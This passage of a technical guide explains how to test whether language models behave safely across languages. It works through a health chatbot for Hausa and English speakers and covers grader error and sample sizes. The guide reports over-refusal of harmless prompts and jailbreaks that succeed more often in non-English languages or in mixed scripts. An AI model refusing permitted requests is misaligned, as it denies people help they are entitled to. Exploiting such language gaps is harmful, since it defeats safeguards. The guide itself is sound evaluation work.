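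Localisation goes further than translation by changing names, institutions and idioms to suit the place. The joint exercise mostly avoided such changes. Under its guidelines, translators were to leave personal names and most technical terms unchanged, which made the versions easier to compare. But this left English names in Farsi sentences, and Vij and colleagues acknowledge that such mixed text makes a safety test less effective. For *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), by contrast, only native speakers adapted the prompts. The Korean team adjusted idioms and honorifics (forms of address that show respect) so that each request remained as harmful as the original.

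Native speakers can also write prompts from scratch, starting with local harms instead of an English list. *XL-SafetyBench* (2026) has 25 kinds of harm specific to each country, based on local institutions, online platforms and laws. A new service has no chat logs to draw on, but it may have records of questions people asked a telephone line or a clinic, which it can use if privacy law allows.

| Kind of prompt | Main cost | What it can show | What it can't show |
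|---|---|---|---|
| Translated | Machine translation and a native reviewer | Whether a model that handles a request safely in English also does so in this language | Harms missing from the English list, or how the model reacts to users' own wording |
| Localised | A native speaker who knows local law and customs, working on each prompt | How the model handles a known harm in a local setting | Harms missing from the English list; comparisons with English are also less exact |
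| Natively written | Native writers, subject experts and new grading rules | Local harms, in wording closer to what users write | How much of a failure rate is due to the language, since there is no English version |

A deployer that wants to know how its service will behave should spend most of its money on native prompts. It can add a smaller translated set to find out whether a problem is specific to the language, which would help it decide whether to change the model or its own instructions. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) compared English, translated and localised versions of the same prompts, which can show whether a difference comes from the language or the local setting.

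They also paired harmful prompts with similar harmless ones, to detect models that seem safe only because they refuse too much. In *TukaBench* (2026), a benchmark for African languages, models often refused close to half of the harmless prompts. A health service might pair a question about a fatal dose with one about a safe dose.

### Rules for grading the responses

In the joint exercise, an acceptable response could give facts but could not promote, enable or encourage harm. This definition left a lot to interpretation. One model explained in detail how to make fake videos of a public figure for spreading false news, and added a warning. The Cantonese annotator read the guidelines as allowing this and marked the response acceptable, but called the definition questionable. The same annotator had to reject two responses about tracing other people's digital art because they lacked a warning,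 even though they gave no harmful instructions.

Other teams generally rejected harmful instructions that came with a warning, so part of the difference between languages may come from the annotators. The Korean team's four reviewers often disagreed, and one sometimes changed their mind on a second reading. *Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2025), an earlier account of the exercise under the network's former name, the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, concludes that graders need more detailed rules.

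Rules for grading refusals have to cover the awkward cases explicitly. The grader's instructions in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (2026) are a good example. Under these instructions, a response is not a refusal if it gives a warning but still answers, or if it answers only part of the request. A response that is garbled or in the wrong language counts as a refusal only if it clearly declines.

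A response can be harmless without being a refusal. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), a grader judged separately whether each response declined the request and whether it gave useful help with the harm. A response can do both, by beginning with a refusal and then explaining how to carry out the request. Gibberish needs its own label because it neither declines nor helps.

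Without that label, a model can appear safer because it doesn't understand the language. In the French part of the joint exercise, a prompt told the model not to discuss space travel and then asked it to decode a scrambled question about the first crewed Moon landing. The model wrongly decoded it as a question about the largest country in the world, so it passed. Some Telugu responses were so hard to read that annotators could mark them as safe, although the models hadn't refused anything.

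*Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026) shows how much this can matter. The table gives its average results for four small models on harmful tasks.

| Share of responses | English | Four lower-resource languages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 64.3% | 52.7% |
| Refusals (estimated) | about 25% | about 25% |
| No usable answer (estimated) | 8.2% | 22.0% |

The models refused no more often in the lower-resource languages than in English, and the fall in harmful responses roughly matches the rise in unusable ones. If all the harmful responses were usable, about 70% of usable responses were harmful in English and 68% in the other languages. A test with only the labels "harmful" and "not harmful" would still make the models look safer in the lower-resource languages. In a separate check, the models could summarise 99.2% of the harmful goals in English, but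 only 10.0% to 48.4% in the other languages.

The guidelines for *AfriGuard* (2026), a project on safety in African languages, set separate scores for safety and language quality and don't count incoherence as evidence of safety. Four labels are probably enough for a deployer: harmful, refused, answered safely, and unusable. The failure rate is the share of answers labelled harmful. The share labelled unusable also matters, because a better model could give good or harmful advice in their place.

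### Labelling by hand

Native speakers should help write the rules as well as apply them. Sitaram, de Wynter and colleagues (2025), in *A Multilingual, Culture-First Approach to Addressing Misgendering in LLM Applications*, did this for 42 languages and dialects. They asked ten native speakers of each whether they agreed with a draft set of rules, revised the rules, and later had three native speakers per language grade the results in 27 of the languages and dialects. German speakers disagreed strongly about using an asterisk in nouns to include all genders. The researchers decided that the model should use one sparingly, and only if the user already had. If they had asked only one German speaker, they might not have noticed the dispute.

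The joint exercise had only one annotator for several languages, including Farsi and Telugu. The annotators could also see which model had written each response and how the model grader had labelled it, which may have influenced their own labels. At least two people should label each response independently, without seeing this information, and then discuss their disagreements.

Human labelling need not be expensive. Hada, Gumma and colleagues (2023), in *Are Large Language Model-based Evaluators the Solution to Scaling Up Multilingual Evaluation?*, paid annotators $14 to $30 an hour, depending on location. If each label takes three minutes, two people can each label the same 400 responses in 40 hours combined, for $560 to $1,200. Clinicians would cost more, but a health service needs them for at least the difficult cases.

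### What the joint exercise found

The human annotators accepted an average of 85.1% of one model's responses and 73.7% of the other's. In every language, the share was within about 10 to 15% of the English result. Overall, the models were weakest against jailbreaks, especially outside English. Jailbreaks succeeded against one model 63.7% of the time in Japanese and 26.3% in English, and against the other 33% of the time in Japanese and 23% in English.

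The overall gap depends on the mix of prompts. Jailbreaks made up 36% of the full set, so the first model's weakness against them would lower its overall Japanese result by about 13 percentage points, even if it did equally well in both languages on everything else. The gap would be much smaller for a service whose users rarely attempt jailbreaks. An overall gap near zero can be just as misleading. In French, the average difference from English was about 1%, but both models did 6 to 8 points better in French on some privacy prompts and 8 to 10 points worse on jailbreaks.

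On privacy, English did worse than other languages. The acceptability of English responses was about 8% below that of the best other language for one model and about 14% below for the other. English responses often began with a warning and then gave out the information anyway. But comparing English with the best of several languages exaggerates the difference, because the best result is usually partly due to luck.

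All these figures come from a single run in each language. The teams repeated some tests in advance, three times in English and twice in Japanese, and judged the results consistent enough. That is weak evidence for Telugu or Kiswahili, since models tend to be less consistent in low-resource languages. A deployer should run every prompt several times with its product's settings and record how many prompts produce at least one failure.

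### How often the model grader was wrong

The automatic grades made the languages look fairly similar, and the teams found many of the errors only when people read the responses. The model grader and the annotators disagreed on 18.9% of responses in Japanese, 15.0% in Telugu, 10.6% in Mandarin, 8.9% in Farsi, 8.3% in French and 6.7% in Korean. In the other four languages, they disagreed on no more than 5%.

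Most often, the grader had accepted a response that began with a warning and then gave harmful content. For instance, a user who had a lock of a named man's hair asked whether it could be used for a DNA test. The model explained what the test would require and recommended getting legal advice. The grader accepted this as factual and noted the warning, but the annotator rejected it because the details seemed to encourage the test. In Farsi, the grader also missed refusals unless they came at the start of the response, although Farsi speakers often consider it impolite to begin with one.

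A disagreement rate doesn't show whether the grader is too lenient or too strict. It may also include disagreements about something else, such as whether a response was a refusal. This is probably true of the French figure, since the French team reports that the grader and the annotators agreed on acceptability in 97% of cases. The Japanese team published more useful numbers, for 400 responses from each model to prompts other than jailbreaks:

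| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Unacceptable, according to people | 81 (20.3%) | 30 (7.5%) |
| Of these, flagged by the grader | 41 | 11 |
| Acceptable responses wrongly flagged | 0 of 319 | 0 of 370 |
| Agreement on acceptability | 90% | 95% |
| Sensitivity | 51% | 37% |

The grader agreed with people on at least 90% of the responses but missed about half of the first model's failures and nearly two thirds of the second's. Agreement can be high for any rare problem, because most responses are safe and easy to grade. Screening mainly requires high sensitivity, which the grader lacked, but the Japanese team considers it promising for this use because it raised no false alarms. The absence of false alarms may be partly due to annotators having seen the grader's decisions.

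Graders can do much better than this. For *IndicSafeEval* (2026), a benchmark of persuasive jailbreaks, native speakers and a model grader applied the same guidelines in Hindi, Bengali and Marathi. Cohen's kappa for their agreement was between 0.81 and 0.84, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. Because graders vary this much, a deployer has to check its own grader in the language it is testing. A published validation may not help, because *Challenges and Recommendations for LLM-as-a-Judge in Multilingual Settings and for Low-Resource Languages* (2026) notes that some researchers don't compare their graders with people, and others give only one figure for all languages combined.

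### Correcting for the grader's errors

If the grader's sensitivity and specificity are known, a tester can estimate the true failure rate. The formula for the reported rate, solved for the true rate, gives

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) notes that statisticians call this correction the Rogan–Gladen estimator, after the researchers who published it in 1978. Suppose a grader flags 6% of the Hausa responses and has a specificity of 0.99. Subtracting the 1% false-alarm rate leaves 5%, which is then divided by the sensitivity minus the false-alarm rate. With a sensitivity of 0.90, the true failure rate is 0.05 ÷ 0.89 = 5.6%. With a sensitivity of 0.60, it is 0.05 ÷ 0.59 = 8.5%. If the grader catches 90% of failures in English but only 60% in Hausa, a tester who used the English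 figure for Hausa would underestimate the failure rate by about a third.

Sensitivity and specificity are themselves estimates, from responses that people have labelled by hand. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show how to include this uncertainty. In terms of failures, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

[p(1 − p) ÷ n + (1 − θ)² × c(1 − c) ÷ m₀ + θ² × s(1 − s) ÷ m₁] ÷ (s + c − 1)²,

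where p is the observed rate among n test responses, θ is the corrected rate, s is the sensitivity and c is the specificity. People have labelled m₀ responses as safe and m₁ as unsafe to measure the grader.

If the test has 1,000 responses and the sensitivity is 0.60, hand-labelling 100 safe and 100 unsafe responses gives a 95% interval of about 2% to 12% under Lee and colleagues' method, which adjusts for small samples. Labelling another 200 safe responses narrows it to about 5% to 12%, because most responses are safe and even a small error in the specificity has a large effect on the estimated number of false alarms. Lee and colleagues recommend a pilot with about 10 responses of each kind to decide how to divide the remaining labels between safe and unsafe responses. In one of their examples, about 200 labels give an interval narrower than 10 percentage points, partly because the corrected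 score is zero and the interval can't go below zero.

Finding 100 unsafe responses is harder than labelling them. If 8.5% of responses are unsafe, people would have to read nearly 1,200 random ones to find that many. Taking the 100 only from responses the grader flagged would be a mistake, because the grader's measured sensitivity would then be 100% however many unsafe responses it missed.

A simpler approach is to have people read all 60 flagged responses and a random 200 of the other 940. If they confirm 51 of the flagged ones and find 7 failures among the 200, the estimated failure rate is (51 + 940 × 7 ÷ 200) ÷ 1,000, or 8.4%. This takes only 260 labels and doesn't require a separate estimate of sensitivity, but the tester has to repeat it for each new model.

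The correction becomes unstable when the grader is weak, because the denominator is then close to zero. If the sensitivity is 0.30 and the specificity is 0.80, the denominator is 0.10, and an error of one percentage point in the observed rate changes the corrected rate by ten points. The corrected rate can also be negative. For example, it is negative if a grader with a specificity of 0.99 flags 0.5% of responses.

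The formula cannot correct the result of a grader that flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a grader for agents that handle transactions. The grader recognised only about a fifth of the failure patterns and reported no failures in one batch. Without human labels, a result of zero from such a grader gives no upper limit on the true failure rate.

It is also risky to measure a grader's error rates on one model's responses and reuse them for another model. In the Japanese figures, the grader flagged 2.75% of the second model's responses. Correcting this with the grader's sensitivity on the first model gives a failure rate of 5.4%, but people found 7.5%. The difference in the grader's sensitivity between the two models could be due to chance, since the second model had only 30 failures.

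Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a clearer difference on biology questions. One grader's sensitivity plus specificity minus 1 was 0.09 with one model's answers and 0.38 with another's. Sharing error rates between models can even make the worse model look better with apparent confidence. In his simulations, a method that used hand labels from each model's own responses performed better with weak graders. Lee and colleagues object that such methods can be biased if the labelled responses differ in kind from the test responses. Drawing the sample at random from the test, as in the example with 260 labels, avoids that problem.

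### Tests of severe risks

Prompts that test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon may themselves contain dangerous information, so a developer can't give them to a translator as freely as a deployer can give out its Hausa prompts about malaria. The Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026) sets out how developers might handle such tests. The Forum is an industry body for companies that build the most capable models, and CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear.

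These tests measure uplift, which is how much the model adds to what a person could already do, while the joint exercise tested whether the model follows a safety policy. The baseline without the model therefore has to be measured in the same language as the test. If a web search turns up less in Korean than in English, the same answer from a model gives a Korean speaker more help. Local conditions also matter, because instructions that would be of little use elsewhere may be enough to cause harm in a country with few controls on biological materials.

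The Forum suggests dividing languages into tiers, because there are more than 7,000 and nobody can test them all in depth. Developers would test a few high-priority languages fully, more languages at a basic level, and low-resource languages against a minimum safety standard. Jailbreak tests need to cover more languages than this, because an attacker can pick whichever language has the weakest safeguards, even one with few ordinary users. Attackers can also mix languages in one message or write a language in another script.

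Few people can write or grade these tests, because the work requires both native fluency and expertise in a field such as virology. Export laws may limit who can see the prompts, and each translator or online translation service adds a chance of a leak. In the joint exercise, the Canadian team used Microsoft's translator inside Excel to keep its data secure, but the Forum warns against sending highly sensitive material through services that nobody has vetted for such material. It also recommends keeping the tests private and replacing them regularly, because a model may have learned the answers from an English version even if the translation was not in its training data.

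Several of the recommendations are also useful for ordinary deployers. The Forum advises testers to validate a model grader separately in each language and to report results by language and type of harm, along with how often the graders disagreed. It also recommends testing the model and the finished product separately, because a failure in another language could come from the model or from a filter that works only in English. The brief gives no test results or figures for how many companies already follow these practices.

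## Running a local validation and deciding

A real service has to estimate its failure rates from a sample of conversations and then decide whether the model is safe enough. Suppose the health service for English and Hausa speakers already runs a telephone line staffed by nurses and wants to add a chatbot built on a developer's API.

### Decisions to make before the test

Before anyone sees a result, the service should write down which people the test covers, what counts as a failure and how many failures it will accept. Someone who has seen the results can always find a reason to exclude awkward conversations if they want to launch, or to distrust a good score if they don't.

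In this example, the population is adults in northern Nigeria who will message the service in its first six months. Judging by calls to the telephone line, about 70% will write in Hausa and 30% in English. Each conversation is judged as a whole, and it fails if any response gives advice that Nigerian guidelines prohibit, recommends a dangerous dose or tells someone with an emergency to wait. Two people label each conversation independently. The highest acceptable failure rate is 3% of conversations.

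The 3% limit is a judgement about harm and can't be derived from statistics alone. *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), a draft from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), lists what such a judgement should take into account: how serious the condition is, whether another step in the workflow can catch errors, and whether anyone acts on the output without further checks. A chatbot that advises patients directly needs a stricter limit than one that drafts notes for a nurse. The service could make its limit less arbitrary by grading a few hundred recorded nurse calls under the same rules. If nurses give unsafe advice in 2% of calls, a 3% limit means accepting somewhat worse advice in order to reach more people.

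The plan also needs a rule for uncertainty. If the service only required its estimate to be below 3%, a model with a true rate of exactly 3% would pass about half the time. The service instead requires the whole 95% interval to be below 3%. If the interval includes 3%, the service won't launch until it has better evidence.

An overall limit can hide a badly served group. If 60% of users wrote in English and 40% in Hausa, failure rates of 1% in English and 6% in Hausa would average 3%. The service therefore adds a limit of 4% for each language. It also lists a few failures that are too serious to average, such as telling the parents of a child with convulsions to stay at home. One confirmed case of any of these failures stops the launch until the service has fixed the cause.

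### Conversations for a service without users

The service needs a sample that resembles its future traffic, but nobody has used the chatbot yet. It has three obvious substitutes:

| Source | What it offers | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Pilot users | People from the right population, writing in their own words to the actual product | Embarrassing or desperate questions, because pilot users know that someone is watching |
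| Records of calls to the nurses | Real problems, in roughly the right proportions | The spelling and slang of written messages, and anything callers wouldn't tell a nurse |
| Public chat collections | The ways people talk to a chatbot, including long and strange conversations | Most Hausa speakers, most patients and the service's own product |

The service can choose calls at random from its records, which are the best guide to what people will ask about. It can then describe each situation to a pilot user and ask that person to seek help from the chatbot, since pilot users are the best guide to how people will write. The description should avoid medical terms because the user might copy them. Public chats are more useful for suggesting situations that nobody at the service had thought of than for estimating the failure rate.

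Because the service already has a telephone line, it can also run a silent test, as Tuttle and colleagues did with the sepsis model. Nurses go on answering callers as usual, while the chatbot receives a transcript and writes an answer that neither the nurse nor the caller sees. This tests the chatbot on real patients without putting them at risk. However, the transcript includes answers to the nurse's questions, some of which the chatbot might never have asked, so the test will probably make the chatbot look better than it would be alone.

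Published sets of attack prompts are a poor substitute for any of these. In *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, Kaur (2026) compared two well-known sets, AdvBench and HarmBench, with 9,089 queries from a public chat collection. On a standard measure, the attack prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real queries. The sets may resemble real attacks, which the comparison didn't cover. But even a perfect score on the sets doesn't establish an upper limit on the failure rate in ordinary use, unless there is reason to think that attack prompts and ordinary queries produce similar failures.

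### How many conversations to test

Suppose the service tests n conversations and finds no failures. If the true failure rate is p and the conversations are independent, the chance of such a clean result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

upper bound = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 ÷ n.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. About 300 clean conversations therefore support the claim "below 1%", and about 3,000 support "below 0.1%". Kaur gives the exact numbers as 299 and 2,995 and credits this "rule of three" to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand.

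A single failure raises the bound to about 4.7 ÷ n and two failures raise it to about 6.3 ÷ n, so showing a rate "below 1%" would then take about 475 or 630 conversations. Requiring zero failures in 300 conversations will also reject many good models. A model with a true failure rate of 0.5%, half the limit, has only a 22% chance of passing. The service should choose a large enough number of conversations at the start rather than add more until the bound looks good, because each extra look is another chance to stop on a lucky result.

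The number of test conversations needed for the overall limit of 3% depends on the model's true failure rate. A model that fails in 1% of conversations needs about 400 for an 80% chance of passing, and one that fails in 2% needs about 2,000. The service chooses 900, which would give the model roughly a 90% chance of passing if the developer's 1.4% failure rate held for the service's own users. The service assigns 600 conversations to Hausa and 300 to English to get a usable estimate for each language.

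Many published tests are smaller than this. In *PresenceBench* (2026), an evaluation of how models adapt to a user's state, people checked 360 cases for safety and found 13 failures, or 3.6%. The 95% interval runs from 1.9% to 6.1%, which is too wide to show whether the models would meet a 3% limit.

Kaur offers an alternative to the fixed 95% standard, which takes the cost of each mistake into account. Let L be the cost of launching an unsafe model divided by the cost of an unnecessary delay. The best policy is to launch only if

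(odds before the test that the model is unsafe) × (probability of the result if it is unsafe ÷ probability if it is safe) ≤ 1 ÷ L.

If the model is equally likely to be safe or unsafe, and an unsafe launch would be 100 times as bad as a delay, a clean result justifies launching only if it is at least 100 times as likely from a safe model as from an unsafe one. If "unsafe" means a failure rate of 1% and "safe" means 0.5%, this takes 915 prompts without a failure. For 0.1% and 0.05%, it takes 9,204. To use this method, the service has to state how bad a mistake would be, and the answer depends on how accurate its guesses about the harm and the odds are.

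### Why 300 conversations may count as fewer

All these numbers assume independent conversations. If 12 people write 25 conversations each, one writer's conversations will tend to share topics and phrasing, and the model may pass or fail many of them for the same reason. Statisticians measure the loss of information with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ,

where m is the number of conversations per writer and ρ is the correlation between the results of one writer's conversations. With 25 conversations per writer and a correlation of only 0.1, the design effect is 3.4. The 300 conversations are then worth about 88 independent ones, and a clean result supports "below 3.4%" instead of "below 1%". Kaur warns that this division is a rough approximation when failures are rare, and recommends a statistical model that represents the groups directly.

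The loss can be large. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, measured it with Anthropic's models on published tests of ability. One test asks the same maths questions in many languages. Treating each translation as an independent question made the standard error (the usual measure of uncertainty in an estimate) look about half its true size. In a reading test with many questions about each passage, it looked about a third of its true size. A service that translates 30 questions into ten dialects therefore has much less evidence than 300 different questions would give.

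If no conversation contains a failure, the results give no information about how strongly failures cluster, so the service has to assume a value for ρ. A better solution is to recruit many writers and ask each for only a few conversations.

Running the same prompt several times helps with a different problem. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) ran each prompt 20 times on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model. A single run agreed with the majority verdict for 92.5% of the prompts, and the majority of three runs agreed for 95%. Miller's formula shows how much repeats improve an estimated failure rate:

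variance of the estimate = (variance between prompts + variance between runs ÷ K) ÷ n,

where n is the number of prompts and K is the number of runs of each. More runs reduce only the second part. If every response costs the same to grade, a new prompt always improves the estimate more than another run of an old one. Repeats are worthwhile when good prompts are scarce, or when the service wants to find failures that occur only now and then. Miller also advises against reducing the randomness of the model's answers to make a test more precise, since this changes the behaviour that the test is supposed to measure.

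### Severe failures that a sample will miss

If the chatbot handles 1,000 conversations a day, a failure that happens once in 20,000 conversations will occur about every three weeks. To show that the failure is rarer than this, the service would have to grade a random sample of 60,000 conversations and find no instance of it.

Smaller samples provide almost no information about such failures. In one of Kaur's examples, the evaluator considers it equally likely that the failure rate is 0.1% or 0.05% of responses. Seeing no failures in 520 prompts lowers the probability of the higher rate only from 50% to 44%, while seeing one would raise it to 61%.

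The service can search for severe failures directly. A doctor who speaks Hausa might spend an hour trying to get the chatbot to advise keeping a patient with severe malaria at home, changing tactics after each answer. Kaur argues that the whole search counts as one trial even if the doctor sends 100 messages, because each message depends on the answers before it. To repeat the trial, another doctor has to start again without knowing what the first one tried.

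An unsuccessful search is stronger evidence of safety when the method separates unsafe models from acceptable ones well. Suppose the method produces the dangerous advice from 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If the chatbot had a 50% chance of being unsafe before the search, one unsuccessful search lowers that chance to 10%. If the method instead succeeds against 85% of acceptable models, the chance falls only to 40%. To measure the real rates, the service would have to try the same search on models whose weaknesses it already knows, which Kaur says almost no laboratory reports doing.

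A targeted search can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the doctors chose the situations. It can show that the failure is possible, or roughly how hard it is to produce. The service should keep these conversations separate from the 900 and leave them out of the estimate.

### The result

The labellers find 36 failures in the 600 Hausa conversations (6%) and 3 in the 300 English ones (1%). Weighting these rates by the expected traffic gives

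0.7 × 6% + 0.3 × 1% = 4.5%.

The standard error combines the uncertainty in the two languages:

√(0.7² × 0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 600 + 0.3² × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 300) = 0.70 percentage points.

Adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors gives an approximate 95% interval of 3.1% to 5.9%, which is entirely above the 3% limit. The interval for Hausa alone is about 4.2% to 8.2%, which is also above the 4% limit for a single language.

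The estimate is more than three times the developer's 1.4%, but the developer's test could still be accurate. The service's language mix alone would raise the developer's figure to 3.8%, and the remaining 0.7 points could easily be due to chance. The developer may also have counted single responses, which gives a lower rate than counting whole conversations. The service should therefore decide by comparing its result with its own limit rather than with the developer's figure.

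If each writer contributed ten conversations, and conversations by the same writer had a correlation of 0.1, the interval would widen to about 2.6% to 6.4%. It would then include 3%, but the model would still fail the test because the rule requires the whole interval to be below the limit. The estimate also depends on the traffic shares, which are uncertain. Each change of 10 percentage points in the Hausa share moves the estimate by half a percentage point, so the Hausa share would have to fall to 40% before the estimate reached 3%.

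### What the service can do next

The service could launch anyway. At 1,000 conversations a day, it should expect about 45 with unsafe advice, 42 of them in Hausa. The best argument for launching is that some Hausa speakers currently get no advice at all, or get it from someone who sells medicines. That is a serious argument, but the service should have considered it when it set the limit, because the limit no longer protects anyone if the service raises it only after seeing the 4.5% result.

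An English-only launch would narrowly meet the plan's conditions. With 3 failures in 300 conversations, the interval for the failure rate runs from about 0.2% to 2.9%. But this option leaves out 70% of the people the service wants to reach. Some of them will write in Hausa anyway, so the product has to recognise the language and pass them to a nurse. Others will switch to English, but their English may differ from that of the people in the test, so the 1% failure rate measured there may not apply to them.

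The service could also add safeguards and retest. It might give the chatbot the Nigerian guidelines, or add a filter that sends risky conversations to a nurse. To bring the overall estimate down to 3%, the safeguards would have to prevent more than a third of the Hausa failures. If they prevented 60%, the Hausa rate would fall to 2.4% and the overall rate to about 2%. The service would then need about 2,000 new conversations for a good chance of passing the retest. Two labels for each conversation, at six minutes per label, would cost $5,600 to $12,000 at the $14 to $30 an hour that Hada and colleagues paid their annotators.

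The retest has to use new conversations. If the service repeated only the 36 that failed, it would see an improvement even if the safeguards did nothing. For example, if the model fails in each of those conversations half the time, about 18 will pass on the next run by chance.

Choosing another model makes the most sense if the failures come from the tested model's poor Hausa, because a filter can stop some wrong answers but can't supply right ones. The labellers' notes on the 36 failures should show whether the model misunderstood the questions or understood them and gave bad advice.

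Finally, the service could decline to use a chatbot. UNRIC's *Progress on AI in health should be determined by strength of governance* reports that participants in a World Health Organization forum in Europe stressed the need to be willing to delay or reject a tool that nobody can govern responsibly. This service would have good reason to decline if it found a severe failure it couldn't fix, or if it lacked Hausa speakers to check conversations after launch.

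With these results, the best choice is probably to launch in English, keep nurses on the Hausa line, and test safeguards or another model in the meantime. This plan delays the benefit for most users but doesn't expose them to a failure rate the service has already judged too high.

### Comparing two models on the same prompts

To compare the chatbot's model with a possible replacement, the service should give both the same prompts. Some prompts are hard for every model, so if the two were given different prompts, one might do better only because its prompts were easier.

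Suppose the service runs the 600 Hausa prompts on a second model, with these results:

| | Second model safe | Second model fails |
|---|---|---|
| **First model safe** | 558 | 6 |
| **First model fails** | 24 | 12 |

The first model fails on 36 prompts (6%) and the second on 18 (3%). The 558 prompts that both models passed and the 12 that both failed don't help to separate them. The evidence comes from the other 30, of which the first model failed 24 and the second only 6. The standard error of the difference is

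√(30 ÷ 600 − 0.03²) ÷ √600 = 0.90 percentage points,

so the 95% interval for the difference is 1.2 to 4.8 points. If each model had received its own 600 prompts, the interval would have been 0.7 to 5.3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size, the service needs about 430 shared prompts, compared with about 750 separate prompts for each model.

The saving depends on how much the models agree about which prompts are hard. Miller writes the general formula as

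SE(difference)² = SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation,

where SE is the standard error for each model and the correlation is between their scores on the same prompts. In the example it is about 0.45. With a correlation of zero, sharing prompts would save nothing. (Miller suggests that new tests should have at least 1,000 questions, based on an example that needs 969. But the assumptions in that example imply a variance of 1/12 instead of the 1/9 that he uses, which reduces the number to about 730.)

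Small comparisons can mislead. In *PresenceBench*, a model with special instructions failed in 6 of 72 cases and the ordinary version in 1 of 72, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.116). Halving a low failure rate is especially hard to detect. Kaur calculates that a test needs 4,670 separate prompts per model to have an 80% chance of distinguishing a 1% failure rate from a 0.5% one.

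If the second model also failed in 1% of English conversations, its overall rate would be 2.4%, with an interval of about 1.4% to 3.4%. The service would know that the second model was safer than the first in Hausa, but not that it met the 3% limit. If the estimate stayed at 2.4%, the service would need about 2,600 conversations to bring the top of the interval down to 3%.

Whole conversations are harder to match than single prompts because the user's second message depends on the model's first answer. The service can give both models the same opening message and the same description of the patient, but the conversations will then diverge. The two models' results will correlate less than they would on single prompts, so the service should expect a smaller saving.

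With three or more candidates, the best score is usually partly luck. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) extends Miller's method with a single test of whether any of the models differ. For two models, this test gives the same answer as the matched comparison. The service should still test the winner on new conversations before trusting its failure rate.

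### Launching in stages

A test of 900 conversations can't include everything that users will do, so the service should introduce the chatbot gradually. At first, the chatbot might draft answers that nurses check before sending. It could then answer a tenth of English users directly, and later all of them. IMDRF recommends releases in phases or across a few sites at a time, because this can reveal problems with particular patients, workflows or computer systems before everyone is exposed. Each stage should end with a review of a fixed number of conversations, because two weeks without complaints may only mean that users didn't report problems.

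After launch, the service has to keep grading a random sample of conversations. Suppose the failure rate is 2%, and reviewers check 200 conversations a week and raise an alarm if they find nine or more failures. They will raise a false alarm about once a year. If the rate doubles to 4%, they will notice after two or three weeks on average. If they check only 50 conversations a week and raise an alarm at four or more failures, they will raise about as many false alarms but take about seven weeks to notice the same change.

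The service can monitor some warning signs without grading conversations. If the share of questions in Hausa or about pregnancy rises, it can put the new shares into the segment formula to see how the overall rate would change. Williams and colleagues list world events, new tools and the time of year among the reasons traffic changes. Failure rates also vary from week to week under the same model, so one bad week is a reason to check more conversations before replacing the model. After even one failure from the severe list, however, the service should immediately stop the chatbot or send such cases to a nurse.

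Complaints and flagged conversations are a good way to find serious problems, but the service can't calculate a failure rate from them, because users don't report a fair sample of failures. For example, someone who follows bad advice may never learn that it was bad.

The service should test again after any change to the model, the system prompt, the documents or the filters. It can run the old and new versions on the same saved prompts. If the two versions differ on 2% of prompts and are equally safe overall, it needs about 1,600 prompts for an 80% chance of ruling out an increase of more than one percentage point in unsafe responses. It should add recent conversations each time, because the saved prompts will go out of date and the service may have adjusted its instructions to suit them. A retest every month or two is sensible even without an announced change, since Kirgis and colleagues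 saw a model's behaviour reverse through the same API within two months.

If the new version performs worse, the service needs to be able to return to the earlier one. IMDRF advises manufacturers to maintain this ability and to record versions well enough to trace a failure to its cause. A deployer can return to an earlier model only if the developer keeps it available, so IMDRF also recommends checking a supplier's version history, how often it updates its models and how long it promises to support them.

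A new version can be hard to test in isolation once people depend on the old one. Wong and colleagues would have preferred to run both sepsis models silently, but the hospitals needed live alerts to care for patients, so only the old model ran in the background. The chatbot service could instead keep the old version live and hide the new version's answers from users until it passes.

### Guidance from medicine

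Medical regulators have thought about these steps for longer than most chatbot developers, but much of their guidance is still in draft. The US Food and Drug Administration's *Request For Public Comment* (2025) acknowledges that developers evaluate many medical AI devices mainly on past data or fixed benchmarks, which can't predict how the devices will behave in changing conditions. The document, which the FDA said was not guidance, asked hospitals and companies how they monitor such devices, what prompts them to investigate and how they respond when performance falls. *AI as health care*, an analysis by the law firm Hogan Lovells, reports that the agency's priorities for 2026 include new frameworks for evaluating performance in real use, but that these have yet to appear.

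Hospitals have more direct advice. The Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI issued joint guidance on 17 September 2025, according to Katten's *New Joint Commission Guidance On The Use Of Artificial Intelligence In Healthcare*. Fierce Healthcare's *CHAI and Joint Commission release guiding document for health systems using AI* reports that, under the guidance, hospitals should ask vendors how they validated a tool and whether local validation is possible. Hospitals should also decide who is responsible for monitoring the tool. The Pan American Health Organization's tool for assessing public health projects that use AI covers validation, a monitoring plan and the vendor's obligations (PAHO, 2026).

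The health service could adopt most of this directly, but it would have to decide how many conversations to check and how many failures are too many, because a duty to monitor doesn't include those numbers. IMDRF also warns that the data used to build a general-purpose model typically doesn't represent the patients who will use the finished product. This warning applies to any deployer of a language model.

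### When only the developer has the conversations

A service that builds its own product on an API can usually keep the conversations, with its users' consent. If it told patients to use ChatGPT instead, OpenAI would hold the conversations and the service couldn't measure anything after the launch. This is a good reason to build a product even when an existing one would be cheaper.

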